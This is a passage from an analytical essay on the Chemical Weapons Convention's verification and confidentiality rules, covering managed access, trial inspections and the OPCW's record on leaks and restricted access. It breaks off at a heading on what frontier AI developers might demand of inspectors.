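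Most of the relevant rules are in two annexes. The Verification Annex has 11 parts, including one for each class of chemical and one for challenge inspections. The Confidentiality Annex has 23 paragraphs on how the OPCW handles what it learns. In the table, "VII.8" means Part VII, paragraph 8, of the Verification Annex, and "C.9" means paragraph 9 of the Confidentiality Annex.

| No. | Demand | What the treaty provides | Where |
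|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report only what verification needs, in broad ranges | Partly met: ranges for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, actual totals for Schedule 2 | VII.8, VIII.8, IX.5–6 |
| 2 | Agree each plant's inspection terms in advance | Met for most Schedule 2 plants, optional for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals | VII.24, VIII.19, IX.16 |
| 3 | Give notice of routine visits and limit them | Met | VII.22–30, VIII.15–25, IX.12–21 |
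| 4 | Keep sensitive records and samples on site | Partly met: papers may stay at the plant, but some samples may leave | C.2(e), II.53–55 |
| 5 | Vet inspectors and bind them to secrecy | Met | II, section A; C.7, C.9 |
| 6 | Punish leaks and compensate losses | Punishment but no compensation | C.19–22 |
| 7 | Shield data given to governments | Met only for data that a government receives from the OPCW | Article VII.6, C.4 |

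Companies may declare broad ranges only for chemicals that pose less risk. A maker of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, reports which of five bands its output falls into, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A company with a Schedule 2 chemical reports its total, although the Office of Technology Assessment expected the OPCW to allow an error of a few percentage points. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, so a competitor who obtained a plant's declaration and records of its raw material purchases could still estimate its yield.

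Schedule 2 plants also have to open their records to inspectors (VII.26). At the other commercial plants, inspectors see records only if the host agrees that this would help (VIII.21, IX.18). Inspectors analyse samples at the plant where possible. They can send a sample from a Schedule 2 plant to an outside laboratory if they think it necessary, but they need the host's consent to do so at plants making Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals.

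A state can reject any inspector on the OPCW's list. It can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, so the state cannot use it to delay a visit. Some analysts had wanted inspectors barred from returning to industry for five years, but the treaty did not include such a ban.

The treaty does not address the seventh demand. It tells governments how to treat information from the OPCW, but not how to protect what their own companies report to them, a gap Greco had noticed in the 1991 draft. American companies had to get that protection from Congress.

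### Limits on routine inspections

Routine inspections of most factories are short, and the host knows about them days ahead. The notice periods below end when the team reaches the plant. The 24-hour figure for Schedule 1 comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's summary, and the other figures come from the treaty paragraphs listed.

| Chemicals at the plant | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Yearly limit | Where |
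|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | Set for each plant | No fixed number; depends on the risk | VI |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | Two per site | VII.22, 29, 30 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two per site, plus a national limit | VIII.15, 16, 24, 25 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two per site, plus the same national limit | IX.12, 13, 20, 21 |

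The host and the inspectors can agree to extend a visit. Challenge inspections do not count towards any of these limits. The Schedule 1 rules affect few companies. In the United States, they affected only a handful of drug makers that produced toxic cancer treatments.

The national limit covers Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together. Each year a country can receive three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared in the two groups, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 40 sites can therefore receive five visits, which gives each site a one in eight chance. The maximum starts to apply at 340 sites:

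3 + (0.05 × 340) = 20

The percentage rule alone would have allowed 98 visits a year to the roughly 1,900 American sites that Biden counted, or about one for every 19 sites. The maximum reduced this to one for every 95, so it protected countries with large chemical industries most.

Inspectors also have limited access within a declared site. Companies declare the whole site, but inspections concentrate on the plant that makes or uses the relevant chemicals. Adolf von Wagner, the German ambassador who chaired the final negotiations, explained in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) that declaring whole sites saved paperwork and inspecting particular plants addressed concerns about undue interference in industry. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, inspectors can enter other parts of the site only to the extent that the host agrees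 (VIII.20, IX.17).

### The Confidentiality Annex

The idea of a separate confidentiality annex came from France, which proposed it in a 1989 working paper (CD/901) to gather the scattered rules in one place and make them consistent. By 1991 the draft annex covered the handling of information, staff conduct, protection during visits and breaches of confidentiality, but Greco found it fragmentary.

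The draft system for classifying information was in a separate appendix to the rolling text. Its levels ranged from information for the public, through information for member states and information for the OPCW's staff alone, to information that could not leave the plant. Greco suggested moving the system into the annex, which would have given states a firmer guarantee. Negotiators instead left member states to approve a classification system after the treaty took effect (C.2(d)). The treaty kept a weaker form of the strictest level, under which photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need only for one plant "may be kept under lock and key" there (C.2(e)).

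Under the annex, information is confidential if the state it concerns designates it so, or if the OPCW's director-general thinks that disclosing it could damage that state or the working of the treaty (C.2(a)). Companies have no right to designate information themselves, so a manufacturer has to persuade its government to do it. Greco had thought it might be enough for governments to consider companies' suggestions where necessary.

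Each job description must state what access to confidential information the job requires (C.6), so that staff see only what they need for their work (C.2(h)). The job description requirement was still only an option in the 1991 draft. Inspectors may request only what they need for the inspection and may not record unrelated information they happen to see (C.8).

Staff secrecy agreements expire five years after the staff member leaves (C.9), but a separate duty not to disclose confidential information has no time limit (C.7). An inspector who sold a company's confidential process to a competitor six years after leaving would still violate the annex.

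If a member state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate (C.19). The final annex kept the director-general's power to discipline staff and lift their immunity (C.20). The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that lifting immunity would achieve much unless a government willing to prosecute had custody of the accused. It suggested requiring members to prosecute or extradite offenders, but warned that cheating states might invent accusations to intimidate honest inspectors. The treaty requires members to cooperate only "to the extent possible" (C.21).

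A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW (C.23). The annex does not specify what the commission can order, and it gives companies no way to bring a case themselves. The annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff (C.22). That exemption was already in the 1991 draft, so the treaty text had not moved toward the compensation the industry wanted.

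The annex partly answered Greco's fear that too much secrecy would leave other governments uninformed. Members routinely receive one another's declarations (C.2(b)), which they must keep confidential. According to Dorn and Scott's *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1995), after a routine visit the director-general tries to clear up any doubts with the inspected state. If doubts remain, the director-general must inform the Executive Council, whose members then learn what the inspectors found. Otherwise, Dorn and Scott infer, other governments do not see the report.

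So the secrecy ends if a serious doubt remains, which is when other states most need the information. But one official decides whether a doubt remains, and Dorn and Scott found no deadline for that decision.

### The retreat from the 1984 rule

The American draft of 1984 gave hosts no right to refuse an inspection of a government site. By 1990 many governments were ready to accept this, but the United States was having second thoughts. Johan Molander, the deputy head of Sweden's delegation, described the change in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. In the same issue, *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) explained the British approach to protecting secrets.

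Molander reported that a British minister had said inspectors could enter any site in the United Kingdom. Non-aligned countries would accept mandatory inspections as long as the treaty organisation, rather than the accusing state, ran them. China wanted to limit inspections to sites "relevant" to the treaty and have the organisation examine each request first. Molander thought this review would give a cheating state time to clear out the site. The United States took no firm position all year, while officials in Washington reviewed their policy. Molander complained that the United States "was now finally coming round to not taking yes for an answer".

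Greco attributed the American change mainly to fear of exposing national security secrets. In 1991 the United States, Australia, Britain and Japan proposed in a joint paper that the host and the inspectors should agree on the boundary of the site before an inspection. Critics of the paper objected most to requiring the host's agreement, because a host could in principle block an inspection by rejecting every boundary.

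The positions were still far apart in 1992. According to von Wagner's note, some delegations would allow the host only a few hours to prepare, others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and someone suggested six months. Some wanted almost unrestricted access, while others wanted to let hosts, in exceptional cases, offer only a flight over the site.

Von Wagner's compromise in June 1992 kept the duty to admit inspectors but gave the host up to 120 hours to prepare. The accusing state could send an observer only if the host agreed. The compromise also set no quota for challenge inspections. Some delegations wanted one to guard against too many requests, but others feared a quota would make an exceptional measure seem routine.

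### How managed access works

Suppose one government accuses another of making nerve agent at a chemical site that also contains a secret commercial process. The managed access rules in Part X of the Verification Annex determine how close inspectors can get to that process.

The accusing state first draws a perimeter around the site. The perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through a security fence (X.8). The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives at its point of entry into the country. If the host objects to the perimeter, it has 24 hours after the team's arrival to propose another, which must enclose the whole of the original and should normally stay close to it (X.16–17).

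The host must take the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. The two sides can then negotiate for another 72 hours, after which the host's perimeter becomes final if they still disagree (X.21). But by then the host must also let inspectors inside the original perimeter (X.39). The longest possible delay from the notice to entry is therefore five days:

12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours

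This settled the main complaint about the four-state paper, because the host can still insist on its own perimeter but can no longer use the dispute to keep inspectors out. Inspectors can also monitor vehicles leaving the site during the delay, which makes it harder to remove evidence.

Once the team is inside, the host can protect information unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment and take the other precautions used for routine visits, and it can also limit sample analysis to chemicals on the three schedules and their breakdown products (X.48). In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, recommended that hosts decide beforehand on the smallest part of each object or room that they really had to hide. They could start with a fairly restrictive offer and relax it if the inspectors were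 not satisfied.

When a site has a group of sensitive buildings or rooms, the host can let inspectors enter a set number of their choice. British officials developed this method, called random selective access, during practice inspections at military sites. It keeps inspectors from seeing enough to work out everything that happens there, but the host cannot safely hide a weapon in any of the rooms because the inspectors might choose that one.

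A free choice of rooms gives inspectors a chance of finding chemical weapons, but Cooper overstated its power in thinking that it effectively ruled them out in any of the rooms. If inspectors can choose eight of a building's 40 rooms, and only one contains evidence, they have a 20 per cent chance of picking it. If five rooms contain evidence, the chance of picking at least one of them rises to about 69 per cent. The method therefore works better against a production line that fills several rooms than against a single hidden container.

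A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion in some other way (X.42). It could, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway (X.49–50). Cooper suggested using X-rays, ultrasound or neutrons to help identify the contents of a shell or bomb without opening it. In a factory, the company might let inspectors test the waste from a covered reactor for traces of nerve agent.

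If the host and the inspectors still disagree, the treaty gives nobody the power to overrule the host on the spot. The inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and the Executive Council reviews it (Article IX.21–22). A host can keep part of a site closed, but other governments will learn that it did so and can draw their own conclusions.

### Who was responsible for which rules

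American negotiators often cited companies' trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that military and intelligence secrets were "a much greater problem" in the talks, particularly for challenge inspections at military and intelligence sites. Dorn and Scott likewise attribute the American retreat to perceived risks to national security, and Cooper's examples of managed access came from sites that handled nuclear weapons.

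Earlier military treaties also contained parts of managed access. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let a host cover an object but required it to show that the object was not a banned missile, for example by removing part of the cover. The chemical treaty includes the same method. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let hosts keep inspectors out of "sensitive points", though they had to declare whether any weapons limited by the treaty were inside. Managed access gave chemical companies useful protection, and a Monsanto plant hosted an American test of it in 1990, but defence ministries needed it more and had precedents to copy.

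The case that the industry influenced the text is stronger for the Confidentiality Annex. CMA had asked for such protection before France proposed the annex, and the Office of Technology Assessment saw the annex as a response to the industry. But the annex covers military as well as civilian sites (C.1), and some of its main rules already applied to nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency had to limit its information about plants to the minimum it needed, and its staff could not disclose industrial secrets. Countries also had to approve its inspectors. Negotiators might well have adopted similar rules without lobbying, though perhaps less detailed ones.

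The associations' 1991 plan for wider random inspections succeeded only in part. The United States first supported it, then realised that it would cover highly sensitive military sites that made or stored chemicals controlled by the treaty. To protect military secrets, American negotiators cut back their own industry's proposal by narrowing the definition of the plants open to routine inspection. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, to protect their young chemical industries. The treaty still covered far more plants than the rolling text had.

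Developing countries also played a large part in limiting inspections of Schedule 3 plants. On 4 June 1992, according to the Conference on Disarmament, twelve states, including China, India, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan, submitted a paper on industrial inspections. Von Wagner wrote that his draft rules for Schedule 3 reflected the essence of that paper. The draft rules covered only producers of the chemicals, used fairly high thresholds and largely confined inspectors to the declared plants. He called the rules on the notice, length and yearly number of inspections compromises. Western chemical companies benefited from all these limits, but that does not show that their associations won them.

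Governments also controlled the final drafting. On 19 March 1992 Australia submitted a complete treaty text that combined the agreed parts of the rolling text with proposed solutions to every remaining dispute. In *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, McCormack credits this text with making agreement possible that year and says the chairman, von Wagner, drew heavily on it. McCormack set out to describe Australia's achievements, so he may overstate the text's importance. Von Wagner also credited work by Swedish and other diplomats, and said that on most subjects he had only recorded solutions that delegations had already reached or nearly reached.

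The industry's influence is clearest in rules that matter mainly to factories. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that negotiators added special protections at the industry's request, and gave the limits on sample analysis as an example. It also said that industry experts helped shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. Carpenter said these experts had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what was technically sound. Facility agreements may be another success for the industry, because the associations strongly supported them and Sweden's attempt to abolish them failed. But the Office did not trace individual clauses to an association's paper, and some of its information came from people who had worked for CMA.

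Companies also had to accept several terms they had resisted or would have preferred to avoid. They had to declare actual totals for Schedule 2 chemicals, and inspectors could send some samples to outside laboratories. Any plant could face a challenge inspection, and there was no limit on how many a country might receive. The treaty gave a company no right to compensation if an inspector stole its secrets.

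## Whether inspections exposed secrets or secrecy weakened inspections

Opponents of ratification expected inspections to expose companies' trade secrets, while other critics feared that protecting those secrets would stop inspectors from doing their job. Governments began testing both possibilities in the mid-1980s with practice inspections at working plants, and the OPCW has inspected factories since the convention took effect. No inspector is publicly known to have stolen a trade secret. Secrecy did weaken some inspections, but governments imposed the most damaging restrictions, often for reasons that had little to do with protecting companies.

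### Rehearsals at working plants

Australia was among the first countries to try an inspection. HSP, a research programme on chemical and biological weapons at Harvard and Sussex universities, lists an Australian paper, dated 4 June 1986, on a trial inspection in the chemical industry (CD/698). Three years later, Dutch officials recommended the paper's list of production equipment as a starting point for deciding what equipment states should declare. They reasoned that a cheating state might clean away every trace of a chemical before inspectors arrived, but could hardly remove all its specialised equipment in time.

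Most of the trials came later. Lewis (1989), in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, reported that the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had recently held mock inspections, and that up to 15 more countries planned to. The Conference on Disarmament (1989) published several governments' accounts of the trials, including these four.

| Host country | Date | Plant | Inspectors and time on site | Main result |
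|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 9 February 1989 | A unit making one Schedule 2 chemical and about 30 other products | 5 inspectors, 1 day | They confirmed the declared quantities without seeing reaction conditions or customers' names |
| United States | 21–23 February 1989 | Akzo Chemicals, making ingredients for flame retardants | 6 inspectors, 2½ days | The records balanced, but could not reveal production that nobody had recorded |
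| France | March 1989 | A workshop standing in for a Schedule 2 plant | 3 inspectors, 2 days | They found a diversion that the plant had staged |
| Netherlands | Reported in June 1989 | A complex with more than 100 reactors | 7 inspectors, 13 hours | They accounted for the declared chemical in one reactor |

The American trial took place at Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, where Akzo made dimethyl methylphosphonate, a Schedule 2 chemical. Akzo had volunteered under an agreement with CMA, according to Lewis, and CMA sent an observer. Two inspectors spent three hours comparing the plant's yearly purchases of its main raw material with its shipments and stocks, then eight hours reviewing the daily logs of the main reactor. Their colleagues measured the vessels and interviewed operators. At the inspectors' request, plant staff took samples from the reactors, the waste water and the soil, and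 wiped the walls and beams for traces of earlier products.

The figures matched the company's declaration to within 1 per cent, the error allowed in weighing. That still leaves some room for cheating at a large plant, since a company making 5,000 tonnes a year could divert 50 tonnes without upsetting the material balance.

American officials worried more about production that companies left out of their records. A company could run a reactor, record it as idle and show inspectors accounts that balanced. In their report to the Conference on Disarmament, they concluded that visits alone could not confirm that a company had declared the right quantities. They suggested developing tamper-resistant instruments to monitor the equipment between visits.

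West German officials trusted paperwork more. They thought their inspectors could virtually rule out any significant falsification at the plant they visited, because a large chemical company produces so many interdependent documents. They did not think this applied to small firms or isolated production units. Their argument is persuasive when a few employees are cheating without the company's knowledge, since they would have to alter purchase receipts, weight cards, storage papers and sales lists consistently. It is weaker when a government directs the cheating and can order everyone to cooperate. The convention is mainly meant to catch governments, so the American warning is more relevant.

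### What the inspectors could do without

The West German trial also directly tested the industry's claim that inspectors did not need to know how a process worked. The company and the inspectors agreed beforehand that the company would withhold the temperature, pressure, additives and duration of the reaction. Staff covered those entries in the plant's diary, along with the names of suppliers and customers on other papers. The inspectors saw which countries the product went to, and the company kept the documents on quantities locked up at the plant.

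The inspectors also found a way to look for warfare agents without fully analysing the company's product. The company said its samples should contain no phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine or aromatic compounds. The inspectors mixed the samples together and tested for all five, because Schedule 1 chemicals would have left some of them behind. They found none. This method would fail at a plant like Akzo's, where the legitimate products contain phosphorus.

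But the inspectors did see the quantity and yield of individual batches. Yields were among the figures that companies most wanted to withhold, so the trial supports only part of the industry's claim. The inspectors turned out not to need reaction conditions or customers' names, but they did need quantities. American officials expected that routine inspections would still require "extensive access" to confidential business information.

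The best evidence that inspectors could catch a violation despite the protections came from France. The plant had secretly diverted a small amount of an intermediate chemical. The inspectors noticed, and the plant's representative then explained it as an undeclared sale. The inspectors could take notes only in notebooks with numbered pages, which the plant collected every evening, and plant staff checked any communication with people outside. The accounts they studied omitted prices and the names of suppliers and customers. But they needed the plant's monthly production figures for several years, and the diversion was in the unit they had come to audit.

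The Dutch trial exposed a problem that full openness about one reactor could not solve. Inspectors followed a batch of a Schedule 2 chemical through the process and confirmed that it had either changed into something else or gone into the waste. But the same reaction could take place in most of the site's reactors. In practice the company used one of a few that had equipment for capturing ammonia, and chose which one only weeks in advance, but workers could connect other reactors to that equipment within hours.

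Dutch officials therefore separated two tasks that the rolling text had combined. Inspectors could check what happened to a declared chemical by looking at one reactor and its storage tanks, but they had to look at as much of the site as possible to establish that a plant was not making warfare agents. A company can protect much of its information during the first task, but the second requires inspectors to enter places where the company may be doing unrelated, confidential work.

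### The limits of a friendly rehearsal

All of these companies were cooperating. At Gallipolis Ferry, two of the six inspectors worked for Akzo. The company agreed to the date three weeks ahead and adjusted its schedule so that it would be making the relevant chemical. The French inspectors had signed secrecy promises, and most were public servants under oath.

Such trials provide little evidence about industrial espionage. None of the teams is known to have included an inspector from a foreign competitor, as American companies feared real inspections would. The lack of reported leaks is therefore roughly what one would expect even if real inspections were unsafe.

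They were also an easy test of whether inspectors could catch cheating, because nobody was trying to hide anything except at the French plant, where a diversion was staged. The inspectors' difficulties are therefore better evidence than their successes, since a problem that arises with a helpful host will probably be worse with a dishonest one. American inspectors, for example, could not rule out unrecorded production even though Akzo gave them 16 kinds of documents.

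Time was another difficulty. The West German inspectors finished in a day because they had visited the plant two weeks earlier and planned every step. Officials warned that an international team arriving at short notice, without knowing the plant, would need longer. The Americans recommended at least six inspectors and three to five days on site, after an initial visit of at least three days. The French trial disrupted no production, but supervisors spent the equivalent of three months of a plant manager's work on it.

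Samples caused delays too. The French plant's laboratory was too busy to analyse samples during the visit, so the inspectors collected only air samples and received the results after leaving. The Dutch waited a week for an outside laboratory. After talking to government and industry representatives, American officials recommended sending samples to the treaty organisation's own laboratory for the most precise results. Industry as a whole wanted analysis at the plant, but a company's equipment might not be available or good enough.

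### Britain's harder test

Challenge inspections posed a different problem, because inspectors could enter places that a government badly wanted to keep secret. Britain began practising them in October 1988 at a conventional ammunition depot of about 20 square kilometres, with more than 200 storage buildings. It held a second exercise in March 1989 at a smaller depot. The inspectors could choose any case of ammunition and have it opened.

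In its report to the Conference on Disarmament, Britain said that a host could move a lot of ammunition out of a depot within 48 hours, so it suggested sending an advance party to seal the gates. It also found that seeing only part of a place was sometimes enough to satisfy the inspectors. But neither depot was secret enough to test this properly, so the organisers of the second exercise had to invent some "sensitive" areas.

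Other governments followed with their own practice challenge inspections. The Conference on Disarmament (1990) listed reports from the Soviet Union, both German states, Britain, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia and France. East Germany and Czechoslovakia each held a practice inspection at a chemical plant.

Britain moved on to sites with real secrets, and the inspectors became frustrated. Cooper recalled that in the early exercises they had to fight for access "inch by inch". When they got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded to see more. British officials responded with random selective access, which lets inspectors choose a limited number of rooms or buildings to inspect.

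They used it at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, where the inspectors could enter 20 per cent of the bunkers. Some of the bunkers they picked contained nuclear weapons. British staff went in first to cover sensitive features, under checks to ensure they took nothing out. At another site, which designed and made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and again offered access to up to 20 per cent of them. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the team still could not work out what the building was for.

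Greco reported that Britain confidently concluded from four trials of the method at military sites that inspectors could effectively check even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets. The trials are better evidence that secrets can be protected than that the checks are effective. The inspectors apparently learned little that they should not have, but the sites held no chemical weapons, so the trials did not test whether inspectors would find them.

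### How likely are inspectors to pick the right room?

The method's power to detect a violation depends on how many rooms inspectors can open and how many contain evidence. Suppose that a building has 100 rooms, that five contain evidence of a violation, and that inspectors choose ten at random. The first room they open has a 95 in 100 chance of being innocent. If it is, the second has a 94 in 99 chance, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives the chance that they find nothing:

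95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58

The chance that they find at least one of the five rooms is therefore about 42 per cent. It rises quickly if the host lets them open more rooms.

| Rooms opened, out of 100 | Chance of finding evidence in one room | Chance of finding evidence in at least one of five rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 30 | 30% | 84% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% |

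Inspectors would have to open 45 rooms to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. A host with real secrets may not accept that many. A much lower chance could still deter a government, since it has to decide whether to cheat without knowing which rooms the inspectors will choose.

Inspectors' odds of finding something can also be worse than they look. In very sensitive zones, British hosts divided the space again and offered inspectors access to a percentage of the smaller parts. If inspectors can see 20 per cent of the zones and 20 per cent of each zone they enter, they see only 4 per cent of the building. They would have a 96 per cent chance of missing a single hidden container.

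These calculations assume that the evidence stays where it is and that inspectors recognise it when they see it. Covers are a particular problem because they can hide evidence. British hosts covered only objects and areas they considered too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. This rule suits a munitions store because shells and bombs have a minimum size, but a chemical company may want to cover a reactor or control panel that inspectors might need to examine. Random selection is therefore easier to apply to a factory's offices, warehouses and unrelated buildings than to its production line.

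### Did the OPCW leak?

The OPCW carried out 140 industry inspections in 2000, according to Jonathan Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001). By the late 2010s it was doing about 240 a year, and by the mid-2020s its inspectors had made more than 4,000 visits to industry.

No inspector is publicly known to have given a company's process to a competitor, and no state is publicly known to have brought such a case before the commission that settles confidentiality disputes. This is a much better record than opponents of ratification predicted.

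American officials had good reason to complain about any thefts. Steve Goldman, whose office at the US Commerce Department hosted the inspections of American companies, criticised the OPCW in 2002 for demanding too much access but did not accuse its inspectors of stealing anything. His office had hosted only 35 inspections by then, too few to rule out a serious risk. If inspectors stole a secret on 8 per cent of visits, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of 35 visits without a theft.

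The longer record since then is more reassuring, but a theft might never become public. As the Rohm and Haas case showed, a company may struggle to trace a stolen secret, and it may prefer not to tell its customers and shareholders. The evidence is strong enough to reject the prediction of widespread theft, but it doesn't rule out isolated thefts by inspectors.

The OPCW's best-known leak concerned its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, not trade secrets. Internal documents that became public in 2019 showed that its staff disagreed over what had happened there. In February 2020 the OPCW announced that two former inspectors had violated their confidentiality obligations. The case shows that inspectors sometimes break the rules, though these two were challenging the organisation's findings. It also fits Greco's warning that strict secrecy can make it harder for outsiders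 to judge whether an organisation's conclusions are sound.

### What hosts kept from inspectors

The treaty's record is worse on the other criticism, that secrecy weakened inspections. Tucker thought that member states had increasingly put confidentiality ahead of openness in the treaty's first four years. Some hosts limited access to plants and records so much that inspectors could not get the data they needed. Member states had also approved rules that let a host keep any recording equipment that it claimed inspectors had not properly cleared of unrelated data.

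Another rule required inspectors, before leaving an industrial site, to let officials copy everything in their notebooks, laptops and cameras. Tucker argued that this broke the treaty's guarantee that inspectors' records are inviolable. The copies help a company find out what an inspector has written down, but a government that is hiding something can also use them to learn what the inspectors suspect and what they are likely to ask next.

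The most serious dispute was over American plants. OPCW inspectors wanted to enter buildings outside the declared plant to check that nobody on the site was making Schedule 1 chemicals. American officials refused unless the inspectors named a specific "ambiguity" they needed to clear up. According to Goldman, the inspectors would not name one and wanted to visit buildings chosen at random. After the Americans turned them down, the OPCW recorded "uncertainties" about several inspections in 2000 and 2001.

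The treaty's text supported Goldman. Negotiators had rejected Sweden's proposal to open whole sites to routine inspection, and the OPCW was trying to get similar access in another way. But the American position had a practical weakness, because inspectors may find it hard to identify an ambiguity about a building they have not seen. Britain had used random selection to give inspectors limited access to buildings containing nuclear secrets, but American officials refused to allow this at commercial chemical plants.

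The two sides later found a compromise. According to Goldman, inspectors began to explain what they wanted to clarify and American officials then gave them appropriate access, which resolved all the uncertainties. The OPCW had already acknowledged that the uncertainties reflected a disagreement over access, not a suspicion of cheating. So the restrictions kept inspectors from reaching a full conclusion, at least for a time, but there is no sign that the restrictions hid a violation.

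Tucker wrote that the inspected companies had generally been willing to compromise, while government officials "dug in their heels". He added that the OPCW responded by inspecting the same sites repeatedly, so the companies bore the burden of a dispute between their government and the inspectors. If he was right, the associations' campaign only partly explains the narrow access. Protections that companies had requested gave officials grounds to refuse access that the companies might have granted.

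Sampling also remained rare at industrial sites. The OPCW did not begin taking samples regularly at Schedule 2 plants until 2006, nine years after the treaty took effect, and has since taken them on only about ten visits a year, or roughly 4 per cent of its industry inspections. Confidentiality is one reason for caution, but the trials suggest that time and equipment also matter, because inspectors normally have at most 96 hours on site and cannot wait a week for laboratory results.

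### The effect of the American exceptions

Tucker considered three exceptions in American law serious obstacles to putting the treaty into effect. They allow the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, prohibit sending samples to laboratories abroad, and reduce the number of plants that have to be declared. He thought the first was the most damaging, even if no president ever used it, because a country such as Iran might claim the same right to turn inspectors away, and the United States would be in a poor position to object.

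By 2001 India and Russia had taken steps to copy some of the exceptions in the American law. This is evidence that the law set a bad example, though both countries had their own reasons to limit inspections and might have done so anyway. India had resisted intrusive challenge inspections during the negotiations, long before Congress acted.

The exception that Tucker thought most damaging owed little to the chemical industry, because CMA had not asked for a presidential veto.

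### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

Challenge inspections were meant to catch states that cheated at undeclared sites. Negotiators spent years arguing over perimeters, observers and the right of refusal. No member state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first four years, as Tucker reported, and none had done so by 2025, although governments have rehearsed the procedure.

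American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran, a member of the treaty, still had several thousand tonnes of chemical agents. Yet the United States never asked the OPCW to inspect an Iranian site. Tucker suggested that the United States may not have wanted to reveal how it obtained its information, or may have feared that Iran would demand an inspection on American territory in return.

Both reasons involve governments' secrets. An accuser must say enough about its evidence to justify the request and direct inspectors to the right place, which could expose a spy or an intercepted message. Managed access does not help with this because it protects the host, not the accuser. It should reduce the fear of retaliation, because the United States could use it to shield its own sensitive sites, but American officials may not have trusted it to work against a determined opponent.

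The accuser also takes a political risk. If inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can claim innocence and the accuser looks foolish or malicious. Tucker thought even a justified inspection would probably not produce conclusive evidence, such as undeclared munitions. The longer states went without using the procedure, the more dramatic the first request would seem and the more proof other governments would expect.

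China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia tried to make challenge inspections harder still to request, arguing that a state must first exhaust every form of consultation. The treaty offers consultation as an alternative to a challenge inspection and doesn't require it first. Prior consultation would give a cheating state more time to clear out a site. Molander made the same objection to China's proposal in 1990.

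The OPCW has dealt with real cases of concealment. *The Future of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Daoudi, Hart and colleagues, 2013) mentions the discovery of undeclared stocks in Libya. Libya had joined the treaty in 2004, but the stocks came to light only after Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011. After Syria joined in 2013, states that suspected it of hiding weapons relied on consultations and special investigations instead of a challenge inspection.

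Libya's case shows that a state could hide weapons for years while routine inspections continued. Less protection for trade secrets would not have helped inspectors find them, because routine industry inspectors go to declared plants and the weapons were elsewhere. A challenge inspection might not have found them either, since another state would first have had to suspect the stocks existed and know roughly where to look.

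### Money and the plants that inspectors rarely see

A shortage of money threatened inspections more directly than confidentiality did. By early 2001, about two-thirds of member states had not paid their regular contributions to the OPCW's $55 million budget, according to Tucker. That February its director-general, José Bustani, warned that the organisation might have to cut its industry inspections from 140 to 25 a year. The cut would have affected plants whether or not they had secrets. The United States alone owed nearly $1.7 million for inspections on its territory.

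American delays did further damage. The United States did not declare its industrial plants until May 2000, three years late, because Congress was slow to pass the necessary law and agencies argued over which should be in charge. In the meantime, inspectors could not visit American plants, and European companies received most of the inspections. In 1999, European governments refused to accept any more until the United States complied. Worries about trade secrets and warrants contributed to the delay in Congress but had little to do with the quarrel between agencies.

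The OPCW also had more urgent work than inspecting factories. Daoudi and colleagues say the destruction of weapons was its main focus for its first 15 years. By January 2013, member states had destroyed 78 per cent of the chemical agents they had declared. Inspectors had to observe the destruction, which left fewer of them for industry.

In 2006 the OPCW's director-general, Rogelio Pfirter, wrote in a foreword to Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Implementation, Challenges and Opportunities* that the treaty applied to more than 95 per cent of the world's relevant chemical industry. Even so, most plants could expect to go many years without an inspection. A larger budget would have allowed more inspections, but only up to a point, because the treaty limits how many can take place at plants making Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals.

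Confidentiality has probably weakened inspections most at plants making unlisted chemicals. Inspectors need to look around these plants because some could switch to making warfare agents, but they have only 24 hours and need the host's consent to see records or most other parts of the site. They may also have no facility agreement to prepare them. These limits conflict with the results of the trial inspections, in which teams worked quickly at plants they already knew but needed several days at those they did not.

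Even Goldman, who had defended the limits on access, doubted that inspectors could inspect a large chemical complex effectively under these conditions. He did not want to give them more rights. He wanted the OPCW to develop a standard method for checking that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals, comparable to how it balanced quantities at Schedule 2 plants. A better method would help inspectors use their 24 hours well, but they still could not find out what was in a building that the host had kept closed.

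## Which demands frontier AI developers would likely repeat

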